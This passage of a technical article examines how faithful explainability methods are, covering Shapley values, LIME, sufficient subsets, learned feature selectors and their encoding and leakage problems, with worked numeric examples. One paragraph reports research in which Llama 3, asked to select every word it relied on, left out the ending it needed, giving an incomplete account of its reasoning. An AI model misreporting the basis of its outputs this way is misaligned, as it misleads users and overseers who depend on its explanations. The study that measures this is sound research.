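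Unused features can also get all the credit. Taufiq and colleagues give the example f = exp(x1²/2), where x1 and x2 are independent standard normal features. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−x1²/2 − x2²/2), so multiplying it by f cancels x1 and leaves a function of x2 alone. The joint-baseline score of x1 is therefore always zero, although x1 is the only feature the model uses. Marginal and conditional imputation avoid this error here because the features are independent.

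Both methods must estimate which inputs are realistic, but the restricted method needs less detail. It only has to place each mixed row inside or outside Z, so errors in the estimated density matter only near the boundary. The joint-baseline method multiplies by the estimated density, so an estimate that is twice the true value for one input doubles that input's contribution. Taufiq and colleagues found that their restricted method was much less sensitive to such errors than the joint-baseline method.

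## How faithful is LIME near the input it explains?

Shapley methods need an average output for each subset of features. LIME instead fits a linear model, called the surrogate, directly to the outputs for altered copies of one input. LIME is faithful if its scores predict how the output responds to nearby changes, so its measured faithfulness depends heavily on which changes count as nearby.

### How LIME produces its scores

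LIME first represents the input as a list of parts that can be on or off. For a film review the parts are words, and for a photograph they are superpixels (patches of similar pixels). The algorithm then follows five steps.

1. Make copies of the input with randomly chosen parts switched off.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the kernel width.
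4. Select a small number of parts, such as ten, with a Lasso.
5. Fit a linear model g to the outputs using only those parts, by minimising Σ weight × (output − g)².

The coefficients of g are the scores. KernelSHAP solves the same kind of regression with different weights.

Ana, the applicant who scores 100, has four possible copies. If switching off a feature replaces it with the baseline's value, they score 20, 50, 30 and 100. With equal weights, the best linear fit is 10 + 50 for a high salary + 30 for low debts. The coefficients 50 and 30 match her baseline Shapley values, but the surrogate predicts 90 for Ana instead of 100. If D² is the number of features switched off and σ = 1, the coefficients rise to 59 and 39. As σ shrinks further, they approach 70 and 50, the drops in her score when each feature is removed alone.

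The choice of parts also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. No set of superpixels can explain this, because the tone is a property of the whole picture.

### What stands in for the missing parts

LIME deletes words from text and greys out superpixels in images, which are both forms of baseline imputation. Tables have no obvious way to switch off a value such as a salary. By default, LIME divides each feature into quartiles of the training data and counts a feature as on if its value is in the same quartile as the input's. For each copy of the input, it picks a random quartile for each feature separately, then draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the quartile's edges. Each score therefore applies to a range, such as "salary between 40,000 and 55,000".

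Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that this sampling does not preserve the correlations in the data. Suppose two normal features have a correlation of 0.9. Fewer than one real input in 10,000 has the first feature in its top quartile and the second in its bottom quartile, but one in 16 of LIME's copies does. Marginal imputation at least preserves the correlations among the withheld features, but LIME does not.

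### How the kernel width changes the slope

The kernel's effect is easiest to see without quartiles. Suppose we explain f(x) = x² at x = 1, where the true slope is 2. We draw samples from a standard normal distribution and weight them by exp(−(x − 1)²/(2w²)).

Multiplying the normal density by this kernel gives another normal density, with mean m = 1/(1 + w²) and variance w²/(1 + w²). If x = m + u, then x² = m² + 2mu + u². Since u is normal with mean zero, u² is uncorrelated with u, so the slope of the fitted line is 2m, or 2/(1 + w²). The last column of the table gives R², the share of the weighted variation in the outputs that the line explains.

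| Width w | Centre of the weighted samples | Fitted slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Only the narrow kernels describe the model near x = 1. At w = 1, LIME gives the slope of the curve at x = 0.5, because the samples are centred on 0 and the kernel moves their centre only halfway to the input. At w = 3, the line is almost flat. That is a fair summary of the whole symmetric curve, but it wrongly suggests that the feature hardly matters at x = 1. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because at w = 1 it only brings the estimate closer to a slope of 1.

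The problem with a narrow kernel is that few samples fall near the input when there are many features. With ten independent standard normal features and an input equal to 1 on each, about 24% of samples are within 0.5 of the input on any one feature, but fewer than one in a million are that close on all ten. LIME's tabular software draws 5,000 samples by default.

Tabular LIME's default kernel is wide. It weights a perturbed copy of the input by exp(−k/(2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width and k is the number of features that fall in a different quartile from the input's. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as ν = √(0.75d) for d features. A copy whose features all fall in different quartiles still has a weight of 0.51, and a typical copy, with three-quarters of its features in different quartiles, has 0.61. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default as 0.75√d, which lowers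 the smallest weight to 0.41, and argues that such a kernel isn't truly local.

If all the weights were equal, each score would be the average output when the feature is in the input's quartile, minus the average output when it isn't, with every other feature varying over its whole range. This can be very different from the local effect. Suppose f = x1·x2, both features are uniform between −4 and 4, and both are in the top quartile for the input. Each feature averages 3 in that quartile and −1 outside it. If x2 stays in its quartile, moving x1 out of its own lowers the output by 3 × 4 = 12 on average. With the default width of √(0.75d), LIME gives x1 a score of 1.1. Adding eight features that the model doesn't use, which get scores of zero, lowers x1's score to 0.2 because the default kernel gets wider as the number of features grows.

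Garreau and von Luxburg nevertheless consider the default width satisfactory. In their analysis, very small widths drive all the scores towards zero, and intermediate ones can change a score's sign, as they found in a nonlinear model of wine quality. Using the default width makes the explanation less erratic, but the explanation then describes a much larger region than "local" suggests.

### What tabular LIME recovers

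Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough to read. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews and limited each model to ten words per review. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90% of the words the models used. This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words in simple text models, but recall doesn't measure whether the sizes of LIME's scores are accurate.

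Theoretical results for tabular data are similar. Garreau and von Luxburg derive the scores that LIME approaches as the number of samples grows. If the model doesn't use a feature, its limiting score is exactly zero. This guarantee depends on LIME sampling each feature independently, which also produces the unrealistic copies.

For a linear model, the score of a feature is its coefficient multiplied by

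(average sampled value in the input's bin) − (average over the other bins).

For instance, let f = x, with x uniform between −10 and 10, and explain x = 1. f averages −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5 over the four quartiles. The input is in the third, and the other three average −0.83, so the score is 2.5 − (−0.83) = 3.33. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The input is in the middle bin, so the score is 0 − 0 = 0. When Garreau and von Luxburg made this change for a linear model with ten features, all ten scores fell to nearly zero.

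A LIME score of zero here means the value is in an average bin, not that the model ignores the feature. A marginal Shapley value can be zero for much the same reason. But at x = 1 the Shapley value is 1 however the software divides the range into bins, whereas the LIME score depends on that division, a setting few readers of an explanation will know about.

Binning also keeps the scores constant within each bin but makes them jump between bins. With four bins, x = 0.1 and x = 4.9 get the same score, +3.33, and the same surrogate prediction, 2.5, although the model's outputs are 0.1 and 4.9. At x = −0.1, the score is −3.33. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that jumps like this may explain why other researchers found that LIME's explanations changed a lot after small changes to the input.

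Decision trees cause a different problem. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if both x1 and x2 are in their top quartiles, and 0 otherwise. For an input with x1 in the top quartile and x2 in the bottom one, changing x1 alone has no effect. LIME's default settings still give x1 a score of +0.23, because some of the copies with a high x1 also have a high x2. Marginal Shapley values also credit x1, with +0.09 if the features are independent. Crediting x1 may be reasonable when comparing the input with the whole population, but it doesn't describe the model near this input. Garreau and von Luxburg expect LIME's artefact to be less visible when there are many features.

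*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) had earlier analysed a version of LIME that weights copies by their actual distance from the input instead of counting quartiles. In that version, the kernel width alone can hide a feature. For f = 10·x1 − 10·x2 in a table with ten features, a width of 1 gave scores of about 11.4 for x1 and −4.1 for x2, although the two coefficients are equally large. With a width of 0.53, the score of x2 disappeared.

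The function f = 10x shows why. Suppose x is standard normal and the input is 0.5, which lies in the quartile from 0 to 0.67. The kernel centres the weighted samples on 0.5/(1 + ν²), which is the middle of the quartile when ν = 0.69. The samples inside the quartile then have the same weighted average as those outside it, so being in the quartile seems to make no difference. With the default weights, which depend only on quartile membership, the width has no effect on the scores of a linear model. Binning can still hide a feature, as in the five-bin example.

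LIME is sometimes criticized for attributions that are faithful to the model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that LIME can give weight to suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the outcome but help a model by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose x1 is a signal plus noise, x2 is the noise alone, and the model computes x1 − x2. A negative score for x2 is faithful to the model, which subtracts x2, but it is a false positive if we want to know what predicts the outcome.

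For text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) also derives the limiting scores and finds that they are meaningful for linear models and simple trees. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that when the model is smooth, a superpixel's score resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Integrated gradients depend on the whole path from the baseline to the image, so even for a smooth model the score isn't the gradient at the image.

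### What a good local fit means

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if f is strongly curved near the input. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits f on the perturbed copies and showing the result to the user. This works well in the x² example, where R² falls from 0.99 to 0.02 as the surrogate's slope becomes less accurate.

People sometimes draw stronger conclusions from R² than it supports. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which describes a system for energy data, averages R² over its test cases and takes a high value to mean that the coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well. It treats agreement between repeated runs as similar evidence. But repeated runs can agree on a wrong explanation. For example, with w = 3 and enough samples, every run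 on x² gives a slope of about 0.2.

A surrogate with a small average error can also be far off at the input it explains. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains all five of certain words, and 0 otherwise. We explain a review that contains all five, and give equal weight to the 32 ways of keeping or deleting them. The best linear surrogate has a root-mean-square error of only 0.16, because 31 of the 32 outputs are 0 and a surrogate can get those roughly right. But for the review itself it predicts 0.19 instead of 1. A user could detect the poor fit in this case by checking R², which is also 0.16. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* measures local fidelity by the root-mean-square error over 50,000 synthetic samples.

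*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) found this kind of gap in experiments. It compares a surrogate's error over the whole neighbourhood with its error on inputs where the selected features keep their values and the others vary. LIME had lower error than the paper's own method over the whole neighbourhood but lost that advantage on the inputs with the selected features fixed. Allowing LIME to select more features didn't close the gap and could widen it.

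A high R² shows only that the surrogate fits the copies LIME generated. Suppose x1 and x2 are each standard normal and, in real data, never differ by more than 0.1. The model outputs −x1 when they are within 0.1 of each other and x1 otherwise. If LIME samples the features independently, only about 6% of its copies fall within that range. With no binning and nearly equal weights, the surrogate is 0.94·x1 − 0.06·x2, with an R² of 0.89. Its weight on x1 is positive, even though the model's output falls as x1 rises for real inputs.

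This model is contrived, and a narrower kernel would give more weight to the realistic copies. But the forests in Hooker and Mentch's simulations also behaved differently where there were no data, and tabular LIME takes many of its samples from such regions. A better check is to compare the surrogate's predictions with the model's on real rows near the input. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses separate measures for the fit on perturbed samples, the agreement between runs, and the regularity of the explanations over nearby real data.

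### Why two runs can disagree

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that weighting the samples made LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Green LIME* (2025) calls instability between runs the most frequent criticism of the method.

Researchers usually measure LIME's instability by running it repeatedly and comparing the rankings. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), for example, averages the rank correlation over all pairs of runs. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) made ten explanations for each of 100 images and measured how well the runs agreed on the ranking of the ten highest-scoring superpixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME averaged 0.889, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88 between two runs. LILI and LIME-G, two variants that replace the removed superpixels with realistic content instead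 of grey, averaged 0.852 and 0.723. Grey, the least realistic replacement, gave the most stable rankings, which is another reason not to treat stability as a sign of faithfulness.

A narrow kernel makes the noise much worse. Suppose an image has 20 superpixels, each switched off half the time, and D² is the number switched off. With σ = 1, a copy missing one superpixel has a weight of 0.37, and a copy missing ten has a weight of 0.00005. But only about 19 copies in a million are missing exactly one. The fit therefore depends on the few copies with the fewest superpixels missing, and these change from run to run.

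*GLIME* (2023) proves an upper bound on the number of samples needed for the scores to settle. The bound is proportional to e^(4/σ²), so halving σ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 160,000, though fewer samples may be enough in practice. To reduce the number needed, GLIME draws samples close to the input instead of drawing them everywhere and giving most of them almost no weight.

There are many other remedies. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes DLIME, which replaces the random copies with clusters of data, and US-LIME, which concentrates its samples near both the input and the model's decision boundary. *Green LIME* uses the statistical theory of experimental design to choose the copies, so that fewer model runs give a precise fit. Other proposals increase the sample size until the ranking stops changing, or tune the kernel width. Setting a random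 seed is the simplest fix, but it only ensures that everyone gets the same arbitrary sample.

*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) ran LIME 20 times for each case. Averaging 20 independent runs cuts the random error by a factor of about 4.5, and the spread between runs shows which scores are too noisy to rank. But averaging takes 20 times as much computation and can't correct an error that all the runs share. For example, 20 runs on x² with w = 1 would average close to 1, with little spread, even though the slope at the input is 2.

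Users also have to choose the kernel width with little guidance. On a German credit dataset, *Regional Explanations* (2026) found that small changes in the width shifted LIME's coefficients. Even if a lender averaged out the sampling noise at each width, different widths could still give different explanations for the same applicant.

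## Does a small sufficient subset show what the model used?

A sufficient subset depends on the imputation rule, although finding one doesn't require choosing a kernel width, as LIME does. For Ana, the smallest subset that kept her score at or above the approval line changed with how we filled in the withheld features.

### Three standards of sufficiency

Let S be a subset of the features of an input x, and let τ be a threshold such as 95%. S can be sufficient for the prediction f(x) in three senses.

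- **Conditional:** among real inputs that share the values x_S, at least a share τ get the prediction f(x).
- **Marginal:** if we keep x_S and draw the other features regardless of it, the prediction is f(x) with probability at least τ.
- **Worst case:** the prediction is f(x) for every combination of values that the other features could take.

Suppose f = x1 and x2 is an exact copy of x1. Each feature is 1 half the time, and we want to explain the output of 1 at (1, 1). The table gives the probability that the output stays at 1.

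| Known features | Conditional | Marginal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 100% | 100% | Always 1 |
| x2 | 100% | 50% | Can change to 0 |
| None | 50% | 50% | Can change to 0 |

The subset {x2} is sufficient only under the conditional standard, because every real input with x2 = 1 also has x1 = 1. A conditionally sufficient subset can therefore consist entirely of unused features. Under the other two standards, dropping an unused feature never affects sufficiency, so a minimal subset, which stops being sufficient if we drop any feature, can't contain unused features.

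The worst case also depends on which inputs we count as possible. If we allow only inputs that occur in the data, (0, 1) is excluded, and {x2} becomes sufficient again.

Worst-case sufficient subsets can be large. Suppose a model has 100 independent yes-or-no features, each 1 half the time, and outputs 1 if at least 50 of them are 1. For an input of all ones, a worst-case subset needs 50 features, because the others might all be 0. Under either of the other standards, 15 features are enough at a threshold of 95%.

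A threshold can also be too easy to meet. If a lender approves 96% of applicants, the empty subset meets a 95% sufficiency threshold for every approved applicant.

### Anchors, sufficient input subsets and sufficient reasons

Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed anchors, which are rules that the input satisfies, such as "salary above 50,000 and no missed payments". An anchor's precision is the probability that a perturbed input satisfying the rule gets the same prediction as the original. The early version of the method in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) looks for the shortest rule with high precision. The later version, as *MAnchors* (2025) defines it, looks for the rule that applies to the most inputs among those that reach a precision threshold with high probability.

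Whether an anchor meets a conditional or a marginal standard depends on how the algorithm perturbs the input. If the perturbed inputs follow the distribution of real data, the standard is conditional, and precision is what Dasgupta and colleagues call sufficiency. If the algorithm draws each feature independently, the standard is close to marginal. *GANchors* (2019) argues that the original method's altered images don't represent the training images, and uses a generative model to make more realistic ones. This has the same drawback as conditional imputation. With a perfect generator, the rule "x2 = 1" in the example above would have a precision of 100%.

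The algorithm estimates precision from random samples, so it can return different rules for the same input. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) found an average of about seven different rules per input in Compas, a dataset on criminal defendants. After noise too slight to change the predictions was added, the average was ten, compared with 1.5 for the paper's own method. All of these rules could be precise, so the disagreement doesn't prove any of them wrong. But someone who sees only one rule won't know that another run might have returned a rule with different features.

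*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features whose values lead to the same decision when all the others are missing. In practice, the method uses baseline imputation, replacing the other features with a fixed mask instead of random draws. The model's confidence must stay above a threshold. The search starts with the whole input and masks the least important remaining feature at each step.

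Masking one pixel at a time takes about 500,000 model runs for a 32 by 32 pixel image and more than a billion for a 224 by 224 pixel image. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) therefore uses the model's gradients to mask many pixels at once. The resulting subsets are still sufficient but may be larger than necessary. The paper found small sufficient subsets for photographs from the ImageNet dataset. These subsets show that the model can classify an almost entirely masked photograph, but not that it relied on those pixels alone when given the whole photograph.

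A logical sufficient reason is a minimal subset of features that meets the worst-case standard, meaning that no values of the withheld features change the output. Sampling inputs can't prove this, so researchers search the model's structure, such as the branches of a decision tree. Some researchers use these subsets to argue that Shapley values credit irrelevant features.

### One prediction, many subsets

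Suppose a model outputs 1 if x1 or x2 is 1. At (1, 1), {x1} and {x2} are both minimal sufficient subsets, even in the worst case. If the program checks x2 first and stops as soon as it finds a 1, it never reads x1 for this input. {x1} is still sufficient because sufficiency depends on which outputs the model gives for which inputs, not on how the program computes them.

An input can have many minimal subsets. In the model with 100 features, any 50 features form a minimal worst-case subset for the all-ones input, so that input has about 10²⁹ of them.

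Carter and colleagues' method can return a collection of subsets that have no features in common. According to *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022), each subset must be sufficient and minimal, and the features left over must not be sufficient. For the model with 100 features and a baseline of all zeros, the collection has two subsets of 50. Two subsets are more informative than one because they show that neither half was necessary, but the division into halves is arbitrary.

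### Training a network to choose the features

Searching for a subset separately for each input is slow. L2X and INVASE instead train a neural network, the selector, to choose the features for any input in a single pass. A second network, the predictor, sees only the chosen features and tries to predict the label. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the training objective in a common form. Both networks adjust together to maximise the average of

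log q(y | shown features) − λ × (number of features shown),

where q is the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct label y, and λ is the penalty for each feature. INVASE uses this penalty, while L2X sets a maximum number of features.

The predictor receives the values of the selected features and also information about which features the selector chose. That choice can itself carry information about the label, which is called encoding, so the objective can reward selecting features whose values are not informative.

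Suppose x1, x2 and x3 are independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability 1/2, and the label equals x3. If x3 = 1, the selector shows x1, and if x3 = 0, it shows x2.

| x3 and label | Feature shown | Prediction from the choice of feature | Accuracy from the shown value alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 | 1, always right | 50% |
| 0 | x2 | 0, always right | 50% |

A predictor trained with this selector learns to output 1 when given x1 and 0 when given x2. It is always right, although the explanations show only noise and never x3.

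A selector that gives the correct explanation by always showing x3 also always leads to the right prediction and shows one feature, so the objective gives the two selectors the same score. A third selector scores better than both by showing x1 when the label is 1 and nothing when the label is 0, which reduces the average penalty from λ to λ/2. The training objective can therefore favour encoding over a correct explanation. Jethani and colleagues prove more generally that if the features determine the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution never shows more than one feature.

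They observed this on images of handwritten digits. L2X chose one pixel per image, and its predictor identified 96% of the digits correctly. One pixel's brightness gives little information about which digit an image contains, but the chosen pixel's position can encode the digit, since 784 possible positions are more than enough for ten digits.

Selectors can also omit a feature that determines which other features matter. For a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, makes cardiac imaging relevant to the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the relevant image and then show only that image, so the reader doesn't learn that troponin played a part.

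Jethani and colleagues tested this on three synthetic datasets in which the sign of an eleventh feature determines which of the other ten affect the label. L2X selected the eleventh feature for 24% to 62% of inputs, and INVASE for 38% to 47%, although it matters for every input.

### Predicting from the shown values alone

Jethani and colleagues developed EVAL-X to detect encoding. It trains a separate predictor on inputs with random features masked, so the choice of features carries no information about the label during training. If training succeeds, this predictor gives the probability of the label given only the shown values. In the three-bit example, its accuracy is 50%. A new predictor trained on the selector's choices would learn the code instead, which is a weakness of some retraining tests.

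Jethani and colleagues also proposed REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random masks in the same way and then trains a selector for that predictor. The table gives the results for handwritten digits. A predictor that saw the whole image was 97.8% accurate.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

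L2X's result under EVAL-X is close to chance for ten digits, which is strong evidence of encoding. INVASE's drop is harder to interpret, because Jethani and colleagues thought it had trained poorly on images and therefore chose much the same pixels for every digit.

Two radiologists also ranked four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays by whether the regions shown contained enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X ranked best, with an average rank of 1.08, against 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. This shows that REAL-X chose regions a doctor would look at, but a model could still have made its predictions from something else.

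A high EVAL-X score doesn't rule out encoding either. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) constructed explanations of film-review classifications by picking words associated with the model's predicted label, using nothing else from the model. With ten words per review, these explanations reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X. The words do predict the label, so the high score is correct, but they needn't be the words that led to the prediction.

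### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a precise criterion. An explanation that shows the features in S is non-encoding if

p(y | x_S, the selector chose S) = p(y | x_S).

The equation means that someone who knows the shown values learns nothing more about the label from the selector's choice of features. A method encodes if the equation fails for explanations the method gives with positive probability. The equation fails in the three-bit example, where the left side is 1 for the correct label and the right side is 0.5. A method that always shows the same features can't encode, because its choice never varies.

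One of Puli and colleagues' examples shows why EVAL-X can miss encoding. The three features are again independent bits. The label matches x1 with probability 90% when x3 = 1, and matches x2 with probability 90% when x3 = 0. The EVAL-X score in the table is the average log probability of the correct label, so values closer to zero are better.

| Features shown | Encodes? | Accuracy | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
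|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 if x3 = 1, otherwise x2 | Yes | 90% | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always x1 | No | 70% | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always x3 | No | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| x3, and x1 or x2 accordingly | No | 90% | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The selector in the first row encodes because the value of x1 alone predicts the label with probability 70%, and also knowing that the selector chose x1 raises this to 90%. It still gets the best EVAL-X score of any method that shows one feature. Puli and colleagues prove that only a non-encoding explanation, like the one in the last row, can reach the best possible EVAL-X score, but reaching it may take more features than the user allows.

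This also explains why the evidence on REAL-X conflicts. In Jethani and colleagues' synthetic tests, where the number of features it showed could vary, it always showed the deciding feature. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature in a simulation similar to this example, it encoded as in the first row for at least 80% of inputs. With images divided into four patches, where the colour of one patch determined which animal picture supplied the label, it did so for every image.

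STRIPE-X, their remedy, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a constant times the mutual information between the selector's choice and the label, given the shown values. This mutual information measures how much the choice reduces uncertainty about the label once the shown values are known, and it is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. In the first row it is about 0.10, so Puli and colleagues' constant of 20 gives a penalty of about 2.04. If the constant is large enough, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one. But a large constant also magnifies estimation errors, so a bad estimate could make a non-encoding explanation look like an encoding one.

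Puli and colleagues used STRIPE-X to evaluate explanations from Llama 3, a large language model. They gave it film reviews and asked it to classify the writer's opinion of the film and select every word it had relied on. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, then ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. For more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the film but not the ending, which was needed to tell which adjective that was. A reader would wrongly conclude that only the adjective mattered. Llama 3's explanations scored −2.78 on STRIPE-X, well below −0.69, the lowest score a non-encoding explanation can get when both labels are equally common.

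### When a subset predicts better than the whole input

LIME and SHAP explain one class at a time. If a researcher uses them to explain the true class, the choice of features can depend on the true label. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call this label leakage and show that it can make a few features seem more predictive than the full set.

Suppose half of patients are ill, and two medical tests with independent errors each give the correct diagnosis 80% of the time. When the tests disagree, we can only guess, so using both gives an accuracy of 80%. Now suppose someone who knows the diagnosis shows us one test, choosing a correct one if possible. If we follow that test, we are wrong only when both tests are wrong, which happens 4% of the time. Seeing one test now gives 96% accuracy, compared with 80% for both, because the person who chose it knew the diagnosis.

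This can't happen on average if the choice depends only on the input. No prediction from the input can have a higher average log probability than the true probability of the label given all the features, and a prediction from a subset chosen without the label is still a prediction from the input.

Jethani and colleagues looked for leakage in electrocardiograms, retinal images and hospital discharge summaries. They ranked the features with seven methods, including LIME and SHAP, and gave each method the true label. They then gave only the highest-ranked features to a predictor trained on randomly masked inputs. On all three datasets, several methods' rankings led the predictor to give the true label a higher average log probability with some of the features than with all of them.

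Part of the excess could be estimation error, because the predictor may work better on some subsets than on the full input. Jethani and colleagues checked this with two Shapley methods that never use the label, so in theory their results can't exceed the result with all the features. Each method exceeded it slightly on one dataset, but by less than the methods that used the label did. Leakage is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the excess.

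A user who wants a prediction doesn't know the true label, so this leakage mainly inflates benchmark results. Explaining the predicted class avoids the leakage but can still mislead. If a model gives a patient a 52% risk of death, a method that highlights only the notes supporting that prediction makes death look more likely and hides notes that a doctor may need. In the tests that explained predicted classes, methods designed to avoid this bias did better on average on two datasets but not on the discharge summaries, where LIME was among the best.

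### Choosing features without looking at the others

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give a condition for a selection to carry no hidden information. They use "label leakage" for what Puli and colleagues call encoding, and add feature leakage, where the choice of features gives information about the values of those withheld. They prove that a selector has neither if and only if its probability of choosing S depends only on the values of the features in S. The selector in the first three-bit example fails this condition because its choice of x1 depends on x3, which it withholds.

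Their method, SUWR, meets the condition by revealing features in steps. Each step can use only the values already revealed, and SUWR can't hide them again. In Puli and colleagues' example, SUWR could reveal x3 first and then x1 or x2, so the reader would see everything that affected the choice.

The drawback is that SUWR must choose the first feature without seeing any feature values. This is unavoidable if all combinations of values are possible and the explanation can show only one feature. Suppose there are two features, and the explanation shows x1 with probability p1(x1) and x2 with probability p2(x2). These probabilities must add up to 1 for every combination of values. Changing only x1 doesn't change p2, so p1 can't change either, and the same argument applies to changing only x2. The probabilities are therefore the same for every input, so a one-feature explanation that adapts to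 each input must leak in this setting.

Oosterhuis and colleagues tested the methods on ten independent bits arranged in five pairs. The label was the square of the number of pairs in which both bits were 1. They could calculate the best accuracy possible without leakage for any number of shown features, so they could attribute any higher accuracy to leakage. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and another method, TabNet, all exceeded this limit. TabNet predicted perfectly from only two features, which aren't enough to determine the label. SUWR came close to the limit without exceeding it.

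On a second benchmark, with separate training and test data, SUWR predicted the labels better than the four other methods overall. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that leakage gives a model more ways to overfit. SUWR guarantees only that the prediction used nothing outside the subset, so the subset can still include features the prediction didn't need. On one dataset, 20% of the features SUWR showed were irrelevant to the label.

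### The data or the model

That guarantee applies to SUWR's own predictor, which never receives the withheld features, so a developer who uses SUWR to make decisions gets a faithful explanation in this sense. The guarantee doesn't apply to a separate model that the developer already has.

To explain an existing model, Puli and colleagues suggest replacing the true labels with labels drawn from the model's predictions. The table shows how this changes what each result means.

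| Result | With true labels | With the model's outputs as labels |
|---|---|---|
| High EVAL-X score | The shown values predict the label | The shown values predict the output on realistic inputs |
| No encoding | The choice of features adds nothing about the label | The choice adds nothing about the output |
| No leakage | The choice also adds nothing about the withheld features | The same |
| Worst-case sufficiency | Not applicable | Changing the withheld features can't change the output |

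The first three results use the conditional distribution of the data, even when the labels come from the model. Suppose again that f = x1, and that x2 is an exact copy of x1. A method that always shows x2 predicts the model's output perfectly, gets the best possible EVAL-X score, and neither encodes nor leaks, even though the model never uses x2.

To find out which of the two features the model uses, we have to run it on an input where they differ, such as (0, 1). The marginal and worst-case standards do this, but they rely on the model's output for an input that never occurs in the data.

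## Can exact Shapley values favour irrelevant features?

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) judge Shapley values by the worst-case standard of sufficiency. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal subset that guarantees the output, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above every relevant one.

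Equivalently, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that we could change to get a different output. We therefore never need an irrelevant feature to keep the prediction or to change it.

A model may still use an irrelevant feature, because irrelevance concerns only one prediction. A feature that is irrelevant to one applicant's result can be decisive for another's. The null-player property therefore doesn't guarantee that irrelevant features score zero.

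### A feature that fixes the output and scores zero

Suppose a model has two independent features, x1 and x2, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs 0 if x2 = 1 and 4 if x2 = 0. We want to explain the output of 1 at (1, 1).

The output must be 1 if x1 = 1, but it could still be 0 if we know only that x2 = 1. The only minimal sufficient subset is {x1}, so x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant.

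| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | (1 + 1 + 0 + 4)/4 = 1.5 |
| x1 | 1 |
| x2 | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

The first feature lowers the expected output by 0.5 if it joins first and raises it by 0.5 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0. The second feature lowers the expected output by 1 if it joins first and has no effect if it joins second, so its Shapley value is −0.5.

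The choice between marginal and conditional imputation can't be the cause, because the features are independent and both rules give the same table. The zero for x1 is an average over four baselines. Against (0, 0), where the output is 4, x1 scores −1 and x2 scores −2. Against (0, 1), where the output is 0, x1 scores +1 and x2 scores 0. The other two baselines have x1 = 1 and the same output as our input, so both features score 0. Changing x1 affects the output in both of the first two comparisons, but its scores of −1 and +1 cancel in the average.

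The ranking depends on the output at (0, 0), which shares neither feature value with the input we are explaining. If the model output c there instead of 4, the scores would be (4 − c)/8 for x1 and −c/8 for x2. For any c above 2, x2 has the larger absolute score, even though x1 alone determines the output at (1, 1) whatever c is.

### How common are such cases?

Huang and Marques-Silva first raised the problem in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), for Boolean functions, whose features and outputs are all 0 or 1. They found their examples by checking every function with up to four features. Among the non-constant functions with four features:

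- more than 99% give a non-zero score to some irrelevant feature
- more than 55% rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one
- 1.9% give an irrelevant feature the highest score of all
- none gives zero to every relevant feature and a non-zero score to every irrelevant one, as the two-feature model above does.

These are shares of functions rather than predictions, and a function counts if the problem appears for at least one of its 16 inputs. The search also gives every function equal weight, although most follow no simple pattern and don't resemble anything a training algorithm would produce.

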